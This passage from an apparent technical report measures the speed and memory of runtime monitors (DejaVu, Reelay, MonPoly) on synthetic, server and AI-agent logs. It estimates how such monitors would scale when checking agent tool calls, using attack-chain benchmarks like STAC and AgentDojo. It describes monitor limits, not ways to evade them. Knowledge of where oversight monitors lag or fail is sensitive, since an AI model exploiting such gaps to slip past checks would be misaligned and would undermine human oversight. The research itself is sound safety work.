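Reelay combines BDDs for the values with interval sets from marking the future. Each mark records when it ends, so the monitor does not have to update it as time passes. For rules without variables, window length therefore has almost no effect on speed. In one of Ulus's tests, Reelay took 197 nanoseconds per message with a time limit of 10 and 182 with a limit of 1,000. For rules with variables, interval sets don't remove the dependence on the event rate, because 28,800 approvals given at different times also end at different times.

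Ulus compared the two tools on timed versions of two DejaVu benchmarks, with about a million messages per log. The tools use different algorithms here, unlike in the untimed comparison.

| Property | DejaVu, per message | Reelay, per message |
|---|---|---|
| TimedAccess25-50 | 13.7 µs | 5.4 µs |
| TimedAccess25-60 | 99.2 µs | 6.1 µs |
| TimedAccess25-70 | Not finished | 6.5 µs |
| TimedCommands25-50 | 7.9 µs | 5.4 µs |
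| TimedCommands25-60 | 7.9 µs | 5.5 µs |
| TimedCommands25-70 | Not finished | 5.5 µs |

Ulus says that the time constraints increase from row to row but does not explain the numbers in the names. The numbers look like a window from 25 to 50 time units, but DejaVu has no operator for such a window. They could instead be two separate limits in the same rule, with only the larger one changing.

On TimedAccess, DejaVu's time per message rose sevenfold between the first and second rows, while Reelay's rose by 20% over all three. If the second number is the limit, it grew by only a fifth between DejaVu's first two rows, and the elapsed times need seven bits in both. The number of bits alone therefore cannot explain the slowdown. Larger BDDs, which DejaVu must update as time passes, are a more likely cause, but Ulus does not examine this. DejaVu's performance is also hard to predict from shorter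 windows. On TimedCommands, it ran at the same speed on the first two versions but did not finish the third.

These speeds would be fast enough for an agent, since even 99.2 microseconds per message allows about 10,000 events per second. The window lengths are more of a concern. Ulus ran the comparison in discrete time, so the limits probably count messages, which would make the largest 70 messages. An agent making 20 calls a minute would make 70 calls in three and a half minutes and 28,800 in a 24-hour window.

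## Measured memory and latency, from server logs to agent traces

DejaVu and Reelay reached their speeds on synthetic logs. In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues tested MonPoly on a platform in daily use, which runs applications on more than 1,200 machines, called nodes. The nodes form subnets of 13 to 40 members, and all nodes in a subnet run the same applications and have to agree on every step. Together, the nodes write about 1,500 log entries a second, or more than 400 GB a day.

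Basin and colleagues used 67 logs from software tests and a three-hour log from the production system, and translated the relevant entries into events. The median test log had 1,394 events, and the production log had 1.55 million, or 144 a second. An agent that produces 20 events a minute would need 70 minutes to produce as many events as the median test log and 54 days to produce as many as the production log.

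### Eight rules for the Internet Computer

All eight rules depend on which nodes are active or which subnet they belong to. A node belongs to a subnet from the event that adds it until the event that removes it, so the rules contain a condition of the form ¬remove(n,s) S add(n,s), much like the file rule. Some rules concern blocks, which are batches of requests. Each subnet keeps its blocks in a chain, and a block's height is its position in the chain. When the nodes finalize a block, they add it to the chain permanently.

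| Rule | Operators in the formula | Median memory, tests | Highest memory, tests | Time per event, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors: active nodes log no errors | 11 | 10 MiB | 10 MiB | 3.93 ms |
| Logging: a node logs about as often as the rest of its subnet | 1,098 | 11 MiB | 1,265 MiB | Not finished in 4 hours |
| Connections: nodes receive connection attempts only from their own subnet | 39 | 10 MiB | 1,109 MiB | Not finished in 4 hours |
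| Reboots: a data center has at most two unplanned reboots in 30 minutes | 21 | 10 MiB | 11 MiB | 3.54 ms |
| Progress: a subnet finalizes the next block within 80 seconds | 89 | 10 MiB | 19 MiB | – |
| Agreement: a subnet never finalizes two different blocks at one height | 22 | 10 MiB | 16 MiB | – |
| Recovery: a node whose data has diverged recovers before the test ends | 13 | 10 MiB | 10 MiB | – |
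| Validation: over two thirds of a subnet's nodes validate a new block in time | 229 | 13 MiB | 26 MiB | – |

The last four rules need detailed log entries that the production system does not write. For the recovery rule, the translation adds an event at the end of each test, like the "end" event in the rule about leftover accounts.

The agreement rule is the closest match to the recipient rule. A node could finalize a wrong block at an old height at any time, so an exact monitor has to store the block at every height. A subnet produces up to one block a second, so the longest test, which took about six hours, could have produced about 22,000 blocks. MonPoly's memory for this rule never exceeded 16 MiB, which fits the earlier estimate that unavoidable growth is slow.

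The logging and connection rules needed over a gigabyte in some tests. The table leaves out five test runs that exceeded a 30-minute limit. Basin and colleagues give 5 GiB as the overall peak, so that peak probably occurred in one of those runs. Formula length does not explain the difference in memory use, because the connection rule has fewer operators than the progress rule.

### Many copies of one set

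Basin and colleagues attribute this memory use to repeated copies of the subnet membership set. Both rules refer to membership over a recent period, which is 15 minutes for the connection rule. Membership rarely changes, but MonPoly keeps storing the set, and the number of copies grows with the number of time points per second.

An agent rule can have the same problem. Suppose the agent may write to any file that was open at some time in the last 15 minutes:

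P[0,15min] (¬close(f) S open(f))

If 1,000 files are open and the agent produces 20 events a minute, the window covers about 300 events. One copy of the set per event makes 300,000 rows. A monitor that keeps only the latest time for each file needs 1,000 rows, but it has to renew all of them at every event, because every open file satisfies the inner condition again. The following formula avoids both costs:

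(¬close(f) S open(f)) ∨ P[0,15min] close(f)

It allows a write if the file is open or the agent closed it in the last 15 minutes. The monitor stores each open file once and adds one row for each recently closed file. The two formulas differ only in unusual cases, such as when the agent closes a file it never opened.

The production system has ten times as many nodes as the test systems. Since the logging and connection rules require work for every node at every event, the monitor did not finish checking either rule on the three-hour log within four hours.

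### Keeping up with a live stream

MonPoly and the translation step took 3.93 milliseconds per event for the error rule, so they processed the three-hour log in about 1.7 hours. They can keep up with the log's average event rate, but a burst at twice that rate can create a queue.

The averages are a poor guide to the latency of the slowest event. In the tests, the highest average for any log was between 139 and 151 milliseconds per event for each of the eight rules. The rules are very different, so such similar values suggest that MonPoly's start-up time accounted for most of the time measured on a very short log.

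Basin and colleagues measured delays directly by replaying the production log at its original speed and recording how far MonPoly's input fell behind the timestamps. For the error and reboot rules, the delay rose during bursts of events and fell again afterwards. The highest delay did not grow over time, so MonPoly could check these two rules on the live system. For the logging rule, the delay rose steeply from the first burst, about 13 minutes in, until it reached the ten-minute limit and the experiment ended. The connection rule reached the limit almost immediately.

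### Splitting the values over several monitors

Several monitors running in parallel can handle more events than one. *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring*, by Schneider, Basin and colleagues, divides the work among them by data values. For the recipient rule, two monitors could split the addresses in half, each receiving and storing only the events for its own half.

For a rule about files and recipients, 16 monitors can form a grid with four groups of files and four groups of recipients. An event with both a file and a recipient goes to one monitor. An event with only a file goes to four, one for each group of recipients, because the file could later occur with a recipient from any group.

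This duplication affects the total memory. In the attachment rule, the agent must have read the file and looked up the recipient beforehand. With 1,000 files and 1,000 recipients, the two versions of that rule need the following numbers of rows:

| What the monitors store | One monitor | Each of 16 monitors | All 16 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of file and recipient | 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 1,000,000 |
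| Files and recipients in separate tables | 2,000 | 500 | 8,000 |

One monitor with the better formula stores far fewer rows than each of the 16 monitors with the worse formula, so it makes sense to rewrite the formula before adding machines.

Schneider and colleagues choose the grid automatically, based on how often each kind of event occurs. If all frequent events share a variable and no value of that variable is especially common, each of N monitors receives about 1/N of the events. With less favorable rules, the share can be closer to 1/√N. For 16 monitors, that is 25% instead of 6.25%.

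They tested the method with both MonPoly and DejaVu. One log, from a study of mobile phone data at Nokia, contained 9.5 million events from a single day. They replayed it at up to 5,000 times its original speed, which is more than half a million events a second, and found that adding monitors substantially increased the throughput of both tools.

Splitting reduces the number of events that each monitor receives, but not the number of time points. A MonPoly monitor generally has to update its state at every time point, even if no event there concerns its share of the values. Basin and colleagues suspect that this is why parallel monitors helped with the logging and connection rules but still could not keep up with the production log.

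Finished logs are easier to divide because all the data is available from the start. Basin and colleagues describe a study of access rules at Google in their retrospective on MonPoly. The log covered about 35,000 computers over two years and contained 26 billion events. They split it into 10,000 parts and used 1,000 computers for each rule. Processing took between 2 and 12 hours, so each computer handled roughly 600 to 3,600 logged events a second.

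### Moving stored values between monitors

A good division of values among monitors can become a bad one during a session. *Adaptive Online First-Order Monitoring* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues) gives the example of a rule that a document must be updated before anyone sends it to a user. At first, many different documents are updated, so it makes sense to divide the documents among the monitors. Later, the system sends a single document to many users. One monitor then receives all of these events while the others have nothing to do.

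Dividing the users instead would spread the load, but every monitor would first need a copy of the row recording that document 955 is up to date. Only one monitor has stored that row, and the others would raise false alarms without it.

Schneider and colleagues added two operations to MonPoly for this purpose. The first splits a monitor's tables according to the new division, and the second merges the parts from different monitors by taking their union. The merge works because all monitors have processed the same sequence of time points, so their tables correspond one to one. Schneider and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that a simplified version of the monitor gives the same verdicts as a single monitor.

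In one experiment, a rule linked three kinds of events, P(a,b), Q(b,c) and R(c,d), within ten seconds on either side of Q. Halfway through the log, events of type R became rare. The table compares eight monitors that kept the old division with eight that switched to a new one. The times are for the slowest monitor in the second half of the log.

| Events per second | Old division | New division | Overhead of the switch |
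|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.86 s | 0.89 s | 5.4% |
| 2,000 | 11.05 s | 3.38 s | 3.9% |
| 4,000 | 44.80 s | 14.04 s | 1.8% |
| 6,000 | 111.90 s | 30.75 s | 1.1% |

The new division made monitoring more than three times as fast, and the largest speedup in all the experiments was about tenfold. However, the time still roughly quadrupled whenever the event rate doubled, and adding monitors reduces the time without changing this growth. When twice as many events arrived, each took about twice as long, which suggests that the time per event depends on the number of rows in the window.

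Frequent values can slow monitoring even more. In a similar rule, all three kinds of events shared the variable a, and the log had only 75 events a second. When the values of a were evenly spread, the slowest of eight monitors needed 0.1 seconds for the second half of the log. When nearly all P and Q events had the same value of a, the slowest needed 25.4 seconds. Neither run had adapted how it divided events among the monitors, which may account for part of the gap, but Schneider and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the size of intermediate results.

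A third of the 75 events per second are of type P and a third are of type Q, so the ten-second window contains 250 P events. Each of the 25 Q events per second matches almost all of them, which produces about 6,250 combinations a second. When values are evenly spread, there are almost no matches. The slow log has fewer distinct values than the fast one, so a prediction based only on the number of distinct values would be wrong.

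Saving and restoring a monitor's state is also useful for a single monitor in a long session. In the parallel framework, MonPoly writes its state to a file at regular checkpoints and can continue from there after a crash. Without a checkpoint or a saved log, the monitor would have to restart with empty tables. The framework has no save-and-restore function for DejaVu.

### Comparing MonPoly with a graph that forgets

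Sakizloglou, Ghahremani and colleagues store a system's past in a graph instead of tables (*A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History*, 2020). Each object in the graph has a creation time and a deletion time. Before monitoring starts, their program calculates from the rule how long a deleted object can still affect a verdict. It adds the limits of nested time windows and takes the larger limit when two conditions stand side by side. During monitoring, it prunes objects from the graph if they were deleted longer ago than that.

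The test used hospital records of 1,049 patients with sepsis, collected over 18 months. The rule required that a patient receive antibiotics within an hour of diagnosis. Sakizloglou and colleagues generated two denser logs from these records, covering the same period with about 10 and 100 times as many patients.

| Log | Patients | Graph without pruning | Graph with pruning | MonPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
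| Original | 1,049 | 43 MB | 29 MB | 20 MB |
| Ten times as dense | About 10,500 | 174 MB | 30 MB | 31 MB |
| 100 times as dense | About 105,000 | 1,544 MB | 33 MB | 165 MB |

The numbers are peak values. Between the second and third logs, each extra patient added about 15 kB to the graph without pruning and 1.4 kB to MonPoly, but almost nothing to the pruned graph. On the densest log, the pruned graph was also the fastest of the three, followed by MonPoly.

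The rule's one-hour window does not explain MonPoly's growth, because even in the densest log only about eight patients arrive per hour, too few to account for 165 MB. A likely cause is the translation of graph patterns into temporal logic. A pattern links a diagnosis to other objects, such as the service that took the measurement, and to evaluate the formula MonPoly has to search the past for the events that created those objects. If those searches have no time limit, MonPoly keeps their tables for the whole log.

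Pruning removes only objects that the system has deleted, so it would free nothing in a session without close events. It also takes time, because the program has to recompute its matches afterwards. In this experiment, the program searched for violations once an hour, so it could report one up to an hour late.

Sakizloglou and colleagues tried a second rule, that no patient may leave before treatment. Because MonPoly restricts negation, it rejected the direct translation, so there is no comparison for that rule.

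### Agent recordings in MonPoly

Kekatos and colleagues measured MonPoly's speed and memory on recorded agent runs. They first used the 357 time points from the 483 attack chains of the STAC benchmark, then logs that repeated those points 10 and 50 times. The running times in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Log | Time points | Events per second | Approximate running time | Peak memory |
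|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 357 | 52,000 to 179,000 | 2 to 7 ms | 8 to 14 MB |
| Ten copies | 3,570 | 452,000 | 8 ms | 8 to 14 MB |
| 50 copies | 17,850 | 429,000 | 42 ms | 8 to 14 MB |

The monitor processed a log derived from the AgentDojo benchmark at about 800,000 events a second, also using 8 to 14 MB of memory. It was slower per event on the original STAC log because start-up took most of the time. On that log, a formula with a data parameter ran at a third of the speed of a general one. The difference was less than five milliseconds in total, and it narrowed on longer logs.

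These results show that MonPoly can process such rules quickly, but they show little about how its memory grows. The general rules require an approval before a risky action, regardless of the file, recipient or account. Their only variable is the attack chain's number, so MonPoly has to store only the chains in which an approval has occurred. It reported a missing approval at 347 of the 357 time points, so at most ten time points could contain an approval, and the stored table had at most ten rows.

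Kekatos and colleagues do not state whether each copy in the repeated logs has new chain numbers, and the number of alarms does not show which is the case. Ten copies produced exactly ten times as many alarms, which would happen with old or new numbers as long as no chain has its approval after the risky action. Fifty copies would produce at most 500 stored rows with new numbers and at most ten with old ones. Neither would be noticeable in a total of 8 to 14 MB.

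A log that tests memory growth would need thousands of events that each introduce a new value the monitor has to keep, such as lookups that return a new recipient every time. Repeating a short log is not enough, because it repeats the same values.

### Systems that check rules while an agent runs

The STAC measurements are for finished recordings. A system running alongside a live agent has additional overhead because it has to translate each call, pass it to the checker and wait for the answer. The data it stores also depends on how it checks the rules.

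Maris, a system for enforcing privacy rules, calls MonPoly from inside the agent's program, so it keeps history for each value whenever a rule has a variable inside a temporal operator. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the Maris evaluation covered three purpose-built applications with 20 synthetic queries each. Those 60 queries are too few to show how the stored history grows in a long session.

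Agent-C uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Agent-C's rules can refer to the arguments and outputs of earlier calls, so it needs access to those values. If it keeps the full trace, its memory grows with the number of calls, even when the calls repeat the same arguments.

MENTOR, the travel-booking system, keeps history per value, with a separate record for each pair of cities. Only a new route requires a new record. With 100 cities there are 9,900 possible pairs if direction matters, which limits the history even in a very long session.

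When Agent-C rejects a call, the language model has to generate another one, which adds to the delay from the check itself. If a model call takes three seconds and a check takes four milliseconds, one rejection adds as much time as 750 checks. A rule that raises many false alarms could therefore slow the agent down far more than a large table would.

### How large an agent session is

The public benchmarks mostly contain short tasks. Kekatos and colleagues counted the user's messages in three of them, including τ-bench, which contains 1,980 recorded conversations in which an agent serves airline and retail customers.

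| Benchmark | Average user messages per run |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 |
| STAC | 2.61 |
| τ-bench | 7.08 |

The number of user messages is only a rough guide to the number of tool calls, since an agent can make many calls in response to one message. In at least one AgentDojo run, a rule fired 13 calls before the harmful one, so the run had at least 14 calls. Fourteen calls is still only about 1% of the 1,200 an agent makes in an hour at 20 calls a minute.

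Counting distinct values is even harder. Kekatos and colleagues could identify a recipient or payee in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC chains, and an object, such as a file, in about a third of the runs in each benchmark. The recordings also lack session identifiers, so nobody can join runs into a longer session and count how many values recur.

Without such counts, the size of a long session has to be an assumption. Suppose an agent works for 30 hours at 20 calls a minute, which gives 36,000 calls, and every call introduces a new value. This is close to the worst case if a call can introduce only one value. The result depends heavily on the rule:

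| Rule | What the monitor stores | Estimated memory |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient rule, every call lists a new recipient | 36,000 recipients | 50 MB at 1.4 kB each |
| Order rule, every call adds a new request | 648 million pairs | 10 GB at 16 bytes each |

The first estimate is probably too high because it uses MonPoly's growth per patient in the hospital experiment, where each patient involved several events. The second is too low for a table-based monitor because it counts only two 64-bit identifiers per pair. A computer can easily handle the first rule for weeks, but the second rule needs a better formula or a BDD even for this one session.

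Long values also increase memory use. If a rule compares the text of messages, a monitor may have to store thousands of complete texts. HashMon, a variant of MonPoly, replaces long strings with short randomized hashes. Basin and colleagues report that hashing the texts in a large collection of Amazon product reviews reduced its memory use by a third. Reviews are much longer than hashes, but the saving was probably limited because the monitor also has to store other data and the structure of its tables.

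### Monitor time and model time

At 20 calls a minute, an agent makes one call every three seconds. Most of the measured average times per event are much shorter than that. DejaVu needed 0.03 milliseconds per event on the longest ACCESS log in the 2017 benchmark, and 0.1 milliseconds in its slowest completed run in the comparison with Reelay. MonPoly's 3.93 milliseconds for the error rule would be 0.13% of the three seconds, and the 53 milliseconds it needed per event on the longest ACCESS log would be less than 2%.

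The comparison changes when one call produces many events. Suppose a contact lookup returns 500 addresses and the translation creates an event for each. At 3.93 milliseconds per event, the monitor takes about two seconds, and at 53 milliseconds it takes about 27. MonPoly can reduce this time because it accepts several events at the same time point. The translation can put all 500 addresses into one time point, so MonPoly updates its tables once instead of 500 times. DejaVu does not allow this because it requires exactly one event at a time.

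The Internet Computer's nodes keep writing log entries whether or not MonPoly has processed the earlier ones, so the delay can grow without limit. An agent that waits for a verdict before each call has at most one call waiting at a time, so a slow monitor slows the agent down but does not accumulate a backlog. For such an agent, the slowest event matters more than the average, because a check that takes ten seconds stops the work for ten seconds.

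Sharing a monitor makes delays more likely. Fifty subagents that each produce 20 events a minute generate about 17 events a second in total. At 3.93 milliseconds per event, the monitor is busy 7% of the time and can usually respond immediately. At 53 milliseconds, it is busy 88% of the time, so calls from different subagents would often wait in a queue.
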